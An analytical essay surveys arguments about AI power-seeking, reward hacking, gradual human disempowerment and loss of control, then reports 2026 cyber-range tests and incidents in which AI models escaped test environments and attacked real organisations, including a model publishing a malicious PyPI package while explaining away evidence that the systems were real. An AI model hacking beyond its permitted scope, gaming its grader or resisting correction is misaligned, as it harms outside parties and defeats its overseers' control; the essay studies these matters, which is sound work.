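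Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) names five things that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The paper combines this with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are true, a very intelligent system will not necessarily have good aims, and one with harmless-looking aims may still have reasons to seek power.

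Alexander Turner and colleagues proved part of this as a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a system faces two choices. The first leads to one final outcome, in which people switch it off. The second keeps it running and lets it pick any of three other final outcomes. Nobody knows what the system values, so each of the four outcomes gets a random reward, assigned in the same way and without ties. A system that maximises reward will make the first choice only if being switched off has the highest reward of the four. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the first choice is best with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4.

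The result does not depend on the particular rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be distributed among the outcomes in 24 ways. The highest number falls on the single outcome in 6 of them and on one of the other three in 18. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes, it would be best with probability 99/100. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for decisions over many steps. Roughly, if one action keeps open every option that another does and more, it is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards. They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, so a system that keeps its options open has more of it.

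The theorem refutes the claim that only a creature with evolved instincts could have a reason to avoid being switched off. It is much less informative about actual AI systems. Developers do not draw goals at random, and a system that valued stopping when told to would make the first choice every time. The theorem also concerns perfect maximisers of reward, and Turner has since warned against reading it as a prediction about the systems that training produces. The figure of 3/4 also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If a system could choose whether it was switched off on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and could care which, each choice would lead to three outcomes and the bias would vanish.

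### How strong the bias is

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's list. He imagines a rational agent with randomly selected desires and finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

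In the case with four outcomes, the system is either switched off or stays on and gets one of the other three, without controlling which. Staying on is then better only if the average reward of those three is higher than the reward for being switched off. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is true only half the time.

Now suppose that the second choice is an attempt to escape human control, which succeeds with probability *s*. If it succeeds, the system picks the best of the three outcomes. If it fails, people impose a fifth outcome, which has a random reward of its own. The highest of three such rewards is 3/4 on average and a single one is 1/2, so the attempt is worth 3*s*/4 + (1 − *s*)/2 on average. The chance that it beats being switched off is the same number, which simplifies to

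1/2 + *s*/4.

If success is certain, the figure is again 3/4, but with a 10 per cent chance of success it is only 52.5 per cent. In this model, a weak system has hardly any more reason to resist than to comply. Christian Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it often predicts little, because it is not always possible to tell which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

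This limits the argument but does not refute it. The bias offers little reassurance, because it is weak while AI systems are weak and grows as they become more likely to succeed. Gallow's second bias is also a problem for developers, because an agent that favours keeping its present desires has a reason to resist further training meant to correct them.

### Whether a superintelligence would question its goals

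Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how Bostrom's argument uses the word "intelligence". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), they distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to given ends, from general intelligence, which can also ask whether the ends are worth pursuing. The claim that AI will outgrow human control requires general intelligence, they say, because people have it and a machine would have to surpass them. But they argue that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that turns everything it can into paper clips. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity should also be able to wonder whether paper clips matter that much. If it cannot, they doubt that it has the kind of intelligence that would put it beyond human control.

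The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He defends the standard argument and denies that it needs two notions of intelligence. He argues that a machine good enough at finding ways to achieve its goals, across enough subjects, could defeat people who oppose it. It could also think about those goals without giving them up. Suppose the paper-clip maker predicts a million paper clips if it keeps its goal and ten if it adopts human values. It has to compare these futures by some standard, and its standard is the number of paper clips, so it keeps its goal.

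Häggström seems right that the argument can use the instrumental notion of intelligence throughout. Carlsmith's version does, since none of his three properties involves wisdom in choosing ends. Müller and Cannon can still say that a mind might change its goals as it learns more, as people sometimes do. Nobody has shown that a machine never would, but its new goals need not be better. Müller and Cannon also accept that merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, so they agree with Häggström that dangerous machines need not be wise.

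### Living hardware

The ability to revise one's own goals is also central to a recent argument that digital computers cannot care about anything. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) traces motivation to the physics of living things. Small random fluctuations in an organism's material help move it to act, and its structure channels them. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations so that every component is clearly either 0 or 1. This lets people copy a program from one machine to another, and in Kiefer's view it also means that nothing in the machine has a stake in what the program does. He compares digital information to a sign made of burning letters, where the shape carries the message and lamps could replace the flames without changing it.

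Kiefer argues that real caring requires "mortal computation", in which the software is lost when its hardware fails. He expects this to restrain AI in one respect, because digital systems gain power by copying knowledge easily from machine to machine, which a mortal system could not do. He therefore sees a tension between growing without limit and being a genuine agent. Kiefer also thinks digital systems are unlikely to become successful Machiavellian schemers on their own.

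Kiefer agrees with Landgrebe and Smith up to this point, but he still thinks people have something to fear. People can change their own drives through habit or meditation, whereas a digital agent has no reason to question the rule that sets what it maximises. Kiefer therefore expects it to exploit that rule, a behaviour known as reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera registers no mess may switch the camera off. A powerful system trained to predict its next input could in theory seize resources to make its inputs easy to predict. Other things being equal, Kiefer expects this tendency to grow as a system comes to understand itself and the world better. He warns that "superficial 'alignment' cannot be trusted", and that the most serious immediate risk comes from relying on systems that only appear to be coherent agents.

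Kiefer's theory of motivation is speculative, and he admits that it makes even plankton "deeply aligned" with human beings. Caring of a kind that people share with plankton is weak evidence of how a powerful system would treat them. Even if a will requires living material, machines might eventually have one. Simon (2023), who ends his review of Landgrebe and Smith's book "still afraid", points out that researchers can already assemble and program clusters of living nerve cells. But the practical part of Kiefer's argument does not depend on his physics. If a machine does not care about anything, it does not care about people either, and it may have behaved well in training only because that earned a reward.

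### What training instils

Developers can test this last possibility. Modern language models go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program or another model) scores their work and the scores serve as rewards. In most tasks, the action that earns a high score also serves the user, so developers cannot tell from ordinary good behaviour whether a model is pursuing the score or the user's interests.

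In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which side it took. Later versions sided more with the grader. To side with the grader, a model has to use what it has learned about the grader's wishes when it decides how to act.

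*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during such training and others do not. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. To see why this is plausible, suppose a company runs 1,000 rounds of training. If it uses them all on one task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded 1,000 times. If it spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can be rewarded only 10 times, but a habit of working out what the grader will reward can still be rewarded in all 1,000 rounds.

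These results count against part of what Zador and LeCun said. AI systems have not evolved by natural selection, but training also selects among ways of behaving, and it can give a system a general tendency that nobody wrote into the objective. The results also weaken Landgrebe and Smith's claim that a will cannot arise in a machine unplanned, if "will" has its modest sense. They do not weaken the claim if "will" has its demanding sense, because a model could side with its grader without feeling or caring about anything. Searle could accept every figure and still say that the model only behaves as if it wanted approval.

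The evidence about danger is also limited. The models came from one training run, and companies normally add safety training before they release a model. Pleasing a grader is not the same as seeking power, and a model that tries to please its grader may be easy to manage as long as the grader rewards what people want and can tell whether the model has done it. But such a model has a reason to deceive a grader that makes mistakes, and pleasing the grader gives it no reason to behave well when it believes nobody is grading it.

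## Ragnar Fjelland: loss of control without general intelligence

People might hand power to a machine even if it has no will and would never try to take power itself. Ragnar Fjelland, an emeritus professor at the University of Bergen, raises this worry from within Dreyfus's tradition. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, he calls Landgrebe and Smith's book brilliant and accepts its case against AGI. But he doubts that ruling requires general intelligence, so he recommends that they change the book's title and remove its subtitle and last page.

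By "rule" he does not mean a revolt like the one in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and in which artificial workers decide to exterminate humanity. Fjelland is more interested in the managers of the robot factory, who realise, once the robots have surrounded them, that they were too busy making and selling robots to enjoy the world. He distinguishes what computers can do from what they do to people, and Landgrebe and Smith dealt only with what computers can do.

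### Builders who think the future is fixed

Fjelland says computers may rule even without general intelligence, because powerful people believe in technological determinism, the view that the inventions people make could not have been different. He thinks many of the people who build AI hold this view. Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*, has written that technological progress is inevitable and that people have a moral duty to increase it. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier reports that many influential technologists expect the internet to grow into a superintelligence that takes over before most people notice. Fjelland himself considers determinism bad metaphysics and traces it to Galileo and Descartes, who saw no real difference between the natural and the artificial.

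Fjelland does not explain how the belief would lead to the result, but it could do so if company leaders think somebody will build a certain system whatever they do. They then have little reason to ask whether anyone should build it, and if enough companies reason this way, the prediction comes true. His evidence is thin, consisting mainly of two books, from 2010 and 2013. Even if builders held the belief, machines would not gain any control unless other people came to depend on them.

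### A ship 17 miles off course

Fjelland thinks people become dependent through what he calls the "degeneration effect", in which skills decay without practice. He takes an example from Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*. As an airliner approached Buffalo, the autopilot switched itself off because the plane was about to stall. The captain pulled the controls back when he should have pushed them forward, and everyone on board died.

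Fjelland dates the crash to 1989, but it happened on 12 February 2009, according to *Loss of Control on Approach*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB agrees that the captain's response was the probable cause. But it also found that he had never acquired a good foundation in flying by instruments, and that both pilots were probably tired. An autopilot cannot erode a skill that the pilot never had, so the crash is weak evidence of skill decay.

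His other example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, supports his argument better. In June 1995 it was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading, and the autopilot could not detect the change. With nothing correcting for wind and current, the ship drifted 17 miles off course.

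The officers had several chances to notice. One saw a buoy on the radar where he expected it and didn't check which buoy it was, because the central display gave him no reason to. It was probably a different one, which marked a shoal. Another officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had. He also did nothing when lookouts reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

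The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, along with poor training, bad design and the second officer's failure to act. The officers presumably still knew how to identify a buoy, but they trusted the display and stopped checking, which is not quite what Fjelland means by degeneration. The equipment had virtually no intelligence, so he is right that people can lose control of something important to a machine that understands nothing. But this loss was easy to reverse. The NTSB told the company to train its officers formally and to make them check their position against more than one source.

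Fjelland has a similar worry about chatbots. Writing a text from scratch helps people turn isolated facts into knowledge, and he fears that those who leave the writing to a machine will know less without noticing it. He recalls Plato's story of an Egyptian king who predicted that writing would weaken people's memories. Fjelland accepts that the benefits of writing easily outweighed the loss of memory. The danger of losing a skill therefore depends on what people need it for and whether they could get it back.

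### Why Landgrebe and Smith left this out

Landgrebe and Smith replied that Fjelland is right about the decline of skills. Their own example is map reading, a skill they say every driver had a generation ago. They gave three reasons for leaving such effects out of their book.

One defence of the book is that it asks whether people can create intelligence, whereas judging the value of a technology is a job for sociologists. Authors may choose their subject, but the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, is about what people have to fear, and an argument about intelligence alone cannot justify it.

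They also say that every technology ends some cultural practices and starts others, and they leave it to cultural critics to regret this. That is a fair answer to nostalgia, but it ignores the skills people need to supervise machines. It does a country little harm if nobody can recite its past presidents, but a ship's officer who cannot tell that the GPS has failed cannot take over from it.

Finally, they say that most people already follow stereotyped habits and the opinions of their peers, so the iPhone has only taken the place of the rosary. They add that because the masses have few intellectual interests, it does not matter much how they spend their time. This is the worst of the three reasons. It is hard to reconcile with the admission that skills decline, and it does not apply to the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who were trained professionals at work.

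### Stupid machines and powerful partnerships

Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, thinks the limits of machines are a danger. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2016), he argues that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight. He concludes that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone, so machines will not make people redundant. But he agrees with Stephen Hawking that AI poses an existential threat, which he calls "Artificial Stupidity" and sees mainly in autonomous weapons.

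The laws of war require soldiers to tell combatants from civilians and to use only necessary and proportionate force. Bishop borrows an example from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand the scene, but an autonomous weapon might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. Machines' inability to understand such situations, which Landgrebe and Smith find reassuring, is a danger when the machine is armed.

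Bishop also fears that autonomous systems will drive one another to extremes. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology book called *The Making of a Fly* to $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Suppose one program always sets its price 25 per cent above its rival's, and the rival always sets its price 1 per cent below the first's. Each round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, so a $100 book passes $1 million after 44 rounds. The price rises this way even though both programs do exactly what their owners told them to do and neither has any desires.

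Bishop imagines something similar on the border between the two Koreas, where South Korea installed robots with machine guns in 2010. If the North did the same, a minor incursion might escalate into a nuclear war. But people in a nearby command centre operated those robots, so the example is relevant only if governments remove the operators. A nuclear war in Korea would be a catastrophe, but it would not necessarily end humanity's future, so Bishop shows that machines without minds can be very dangerous without showing that the danger is existential.

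In *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) Is Conceivable*, the psychologist Robert West (2024) accepts that software may never have the kind of intelligence that Landgrebe and Smith describe, which includes motives and a continuing life in the world. But he suggests that general intelligence might emerge "from the interaction between humans and those algorithms". Networks of AI systems could prompt themselves, pursue a long-term purpose and serve their users' wishes. They might destroy humanity or protect it, and West thinks the outcome will depend largely on whether a rich minority or the whole population controls them.

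Landgrebe and Smith answered that a partnership of this kind is not artificial intelligence, because people supply the intelligence. They may be right about the term, but a small group with such a system would be just as powerful whatever the system was called. The main danger West sees is that some people will use machines to dominate others. Smith also accepts this danger when he compares machines to guns.

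### Getting what people can measure

AI risk researchers have described how people could permanently lose control without any machine rebelling. In an early and influential account, *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejects the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise, and then tells a story in two parts.

In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. No such quick experiment can show whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than crime, and easier to raise a company's profits than its value to customers. People already tend to pursue the measurable goal, and AI widens the gap between what they measure and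 what they want because it can search through far more strategies.

At first people notice the problem and improve their measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they need AI to help improve the measures, and that AI also has to be trained on measurable results. Police forces eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors receive reports that make them believe their money is having an effect. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because the systems are good at appearing prosperous. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The agents in Vaid's experiments did the same thing on a tiny scale when they wrote wrong code to satisfy a faulty test.

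In the second part, some systems seek influence for themselves. Training might not remove them, because it favours good performance, and performing well is a sensible strategy for a system that wants more influence. Testing for good behaviour could just teach them to look good. The influence-seeking systems would cooperate until a war or cyberattack disabled so many automated systems at once that people could not recover, because after that they would have no reason to cooperate.

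Landgrebe and Smith could object that the second part presupposes a will. The first part requires only systems that are very good at raising a number, but raising some numbers means predicting and manipulating people, and a follower of Dreyfus may doubt that machines can do that.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned this kind of story into a systematic argument. It has six steps:

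1. The economy, the state and culture give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI will pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
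5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. In the end, people may be unable to influence what happens or even to secure food and shelter, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The unintended influence in step 2 matters most and is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 of its revenue from taxes on people's work. If it treats workers so badly that they produce a tenth less, it loses £8. If AI companies pay £95 of every £100 and workers only £5, the same mistreatment costs the government 50 pence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, but AI could replace them too. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers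 tended to disappear with them. That safeguard would be lost if AI systems could keep such an ideology going.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have lost their say over where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

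Kulveit and colleagues go well beyond Fjelland, who describes damage to people and their culture that better schooling or a change of habits might repair. They describe the loss of the power to repair anything. Companies and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that do not, which makes it hard for most to go back. The decay of skills that Fjelland describes can be part of the process, because people stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, until nobody is left who can do them. Christiano made the same point on the podcast AXRP (2021), comparing AI systems to 100 billion employees. Once they do nearly all the work, he said, people have no alternative to them, and the systems could prevent their own dismissal.

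This argument assumes that machines can compete with people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship, but not that they are conscious or understand anything. Carlsmith assumes less about performance, since his systems need to excel only at some set of tasks that bring power. Landgrebe and Smith can therefore object more easily to this argument than to Carlsmith's, because if machines can never look after children in a playground, some human work will always remain.

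It is less clear whether the remaining work would protect people. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. However, the model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. If that share stayed well above zero, wages might not collapse. Even then, good wages for work such as child minding would not give people any control over an automated army.

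If Bishop is right that a person with an AI will always beat the AI alone, that would also slow the process, because competition would favour companies that kept people involved. But people add delay and salary costs as well as judgment. Someone who needs a minute to approve each decision is of little use to a business whose rivals decide in a fraction of a second.

### Collapse without a takeover

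Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence wiping out humanity. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time. These include manipulation, disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, which researchers usually treat as social or ethical problems rather than existential ones. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed brings down banks, governments and supply chains one after another, and society cannot recover.

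This hypothesis requires less capable machines than the others. Systems far below human intelligence can contribute to every disruption on the list, so the danger would remain even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about everything they say about the mind. However, AI systems need not be in control after the collapse, so this is an existential risk without an AI takeover. The collapse would also have to be permanent, which is hard to establish because societies have rebuilt themselves after wars, plagues and depressions. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose control of the economy without any collapse, and it may even be booming when they do.

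### Whether people would resist

Slow change gives people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, treats people almost as onlookers. The feedback loops these writers describe only make matters worse, and Jedlička finds hardly any room in them for organised opposition. This amounts to technological determinism, the fault Fjelland finds in Silicon Valley.

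Jedlička points out that technological upheaval has often provoked revolt. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and a strike by American screenwriters. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently that Jedlička doubts they would all lose control in the same way.

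Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe. People react to what they believe is coming. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause a violent break in social life, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and protests. They argue that these lose their force once employers and governments can manage without people. So the disagreement is largely about timing. Jedlička admits that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Later labour movements achieved far more, but at a time when factories could not run without workers. People who want to resist would therefore have to act while the economy still needs them, and prosperity might make them slow to see the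 need. Christiano adds that a country that stops early will fall behind the others economically and militarily. That is plausible if AI brings large advantages, but less so if its benefits are modest or if the leading countries agree on limits.

Jedlička argues from history and social theory and does not measure how strong resistance would be. In Vaid's experiments, warnings reduced cheating, which is a small example of the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual accounts. But those experiments involved AI agents, not people.

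For whole societies, one figure to watch is the share of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60 per cent in the United States and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. If their argument is right, the share will fall towards zero as AI takes over more work. A lasting fall would fit their argument, but weaker unions or less competition between employers could also cause one.

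## Hacking tests and real break-ins by AI models in 2026

The gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would require machines that can do most human work, but a single ability could become dangerous much sooner. Hacking is a good ability to examine because an attack clearly succeeds or fails, and because two kinds of evidence appeared in 2026. Testers measured how well AI models could attack simulated networks, and AI companies discovered that their models had attacked real ones.

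### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith used the word "reckoning" for calculating over representations, which computers do superbly. Judgment, in his sense, also requires caring whether the representations are true of the world, and giving them up when they are not. Suppose a demolition foreman's paperwork lists a house as empty, but he hears voices inside. He stops work because he cares more about the people in the house than about the paperwork. A system that only reckons might record the voices, or find an explanation that keeps the paperwork correct, because on Smith's account it cannot care whether the paperwork is true of the house.

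Fjelland concludes in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* that chatbots will always be unreliable. Brian Cantwell Smith did not find the distinction between reckoning and judgment reassuring either. He worried less about superintelligence than about people relying on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgment. He agrees with Landgrebe and Barry Smith that machines lack something important, but draws the opposite practical lesson.

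### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. In its earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes results on a harder range with stronger security and no planted path.

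Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no advice on how to do it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range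 "to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in 12 runs show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a model's success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent, since a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. But the difference between 78 and 100 per cent would hardly matter to an attacker, because two independent attempts at the lower rate would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, for about $340.

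The conditions of the test matter more than the number of runs. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- An error in the setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
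- One of the usual Windows protections was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The test's most important limitation is probably its lack of defenders. An attack that lasts 15 hours gives a security team time to notice it, and AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection. Because of the setup error, the result also does not show whether the models could have got in from outside. In other ways, the test may have been harder than real life, since real companies have careless employees and forgotten old machines. AISI adds that the models might do better with improved tools, a larger budget or a human guide.

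### From April to December

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test range that requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. By December, two models were reliably completing a later, better-defended range.

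Part of this change may reflect only a small gain in reliability at each step. If a model completes each of 32 independent steps 96 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole attack 27 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will do so 72 per cent of the time. But AISI also reported a change in how the models worked. On Zero Energy they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

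Epoch AI was more sceptical about the April model, Mythos Preview. Its June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear whether the model was much more useful in practice for finding flaws. Zero Energy is relevant to this doubt because the later models had to find a route that nobody had planted. However, finding a way through one network is not the same as finding new flaws in widely used software.

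*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, gave models real software and hardware and asked them to find previously unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class, which Irregular calls "Elite".

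AI models can become good at hacking without being built for it. When a second model completed The Last Ones in the spring, AISI said that such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

### Whether hacking needs understanding

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support this rating for both Astra models. Applying this definition does not require deciding whether the models understand networks.

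A follower of Brian Cantwell Smith could answer in two ways. One is that forming and testing hypotheses takes real understanding, which would mean that machines now have some of what the Dreyfusian tradition says they lack. The other is that the models only reckoned, in which case reckoning is enough to take over a hardened network that nobody is defending. The second answer seems more natural for Smith, and anyone who accepts it has to give up the premise that dangerous hacking requires judgment.

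Hacking may suit a system that reckons unusually well. A computer network consists largely of representations, such as files, accounts and permissions, so a program that changes the record of a permission changes the permission itself. Smith's distinction matters more for what lies outside the network. Somebody owns the machines and may depend on them, and the files may look the same whether they belong to an exercise or to a real company. The models that broke into real systems in 2026 went wrong in telling real systems from exercises.

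### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

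All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a mistake in the setup. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times in all to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.
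- In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional one. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered.
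- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down on schedule. The model went looking for it and broke into unrelated organisations' systems, until it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. Other AI companies had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

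### How Claude Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew much of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It also found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

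Mythos 5 is the clearest case. Early in the run, it wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet around it was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. That date was correct, but Mythos 5 took it as a sign that someone had staged the systems. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

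Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly by showing each piece of output it had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The fresh copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

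In another experiment, Anthropic's staff replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

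The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder to stay within the exercise came immediately before its next action. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. The model's recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the instruction did.

Mythos 5 also failed to act sensibly on its own estimates. In one replay, Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that the target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. If winning the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real outsider does harm *H*, going ahead is worthwhile only if 0.95 is greater than 0.05 × *H*, which means *H* must be less than 19. Breaking into a stranger's computer is surely more than 19 times as bad as losing a practice exercise, so the model should have stopped. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent.

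### Whether this is a failure of judgment

Much of this fits Brian Cantwell Smith's diagnosis well. Mythos 5 kept its picture of the world and reinterpreted whatever did not fit. It could classify each piece of evidence correctly, but it had no tendency to act on the answer. For Smith, this is the difference between having a correct representation and holding oneself to the world.

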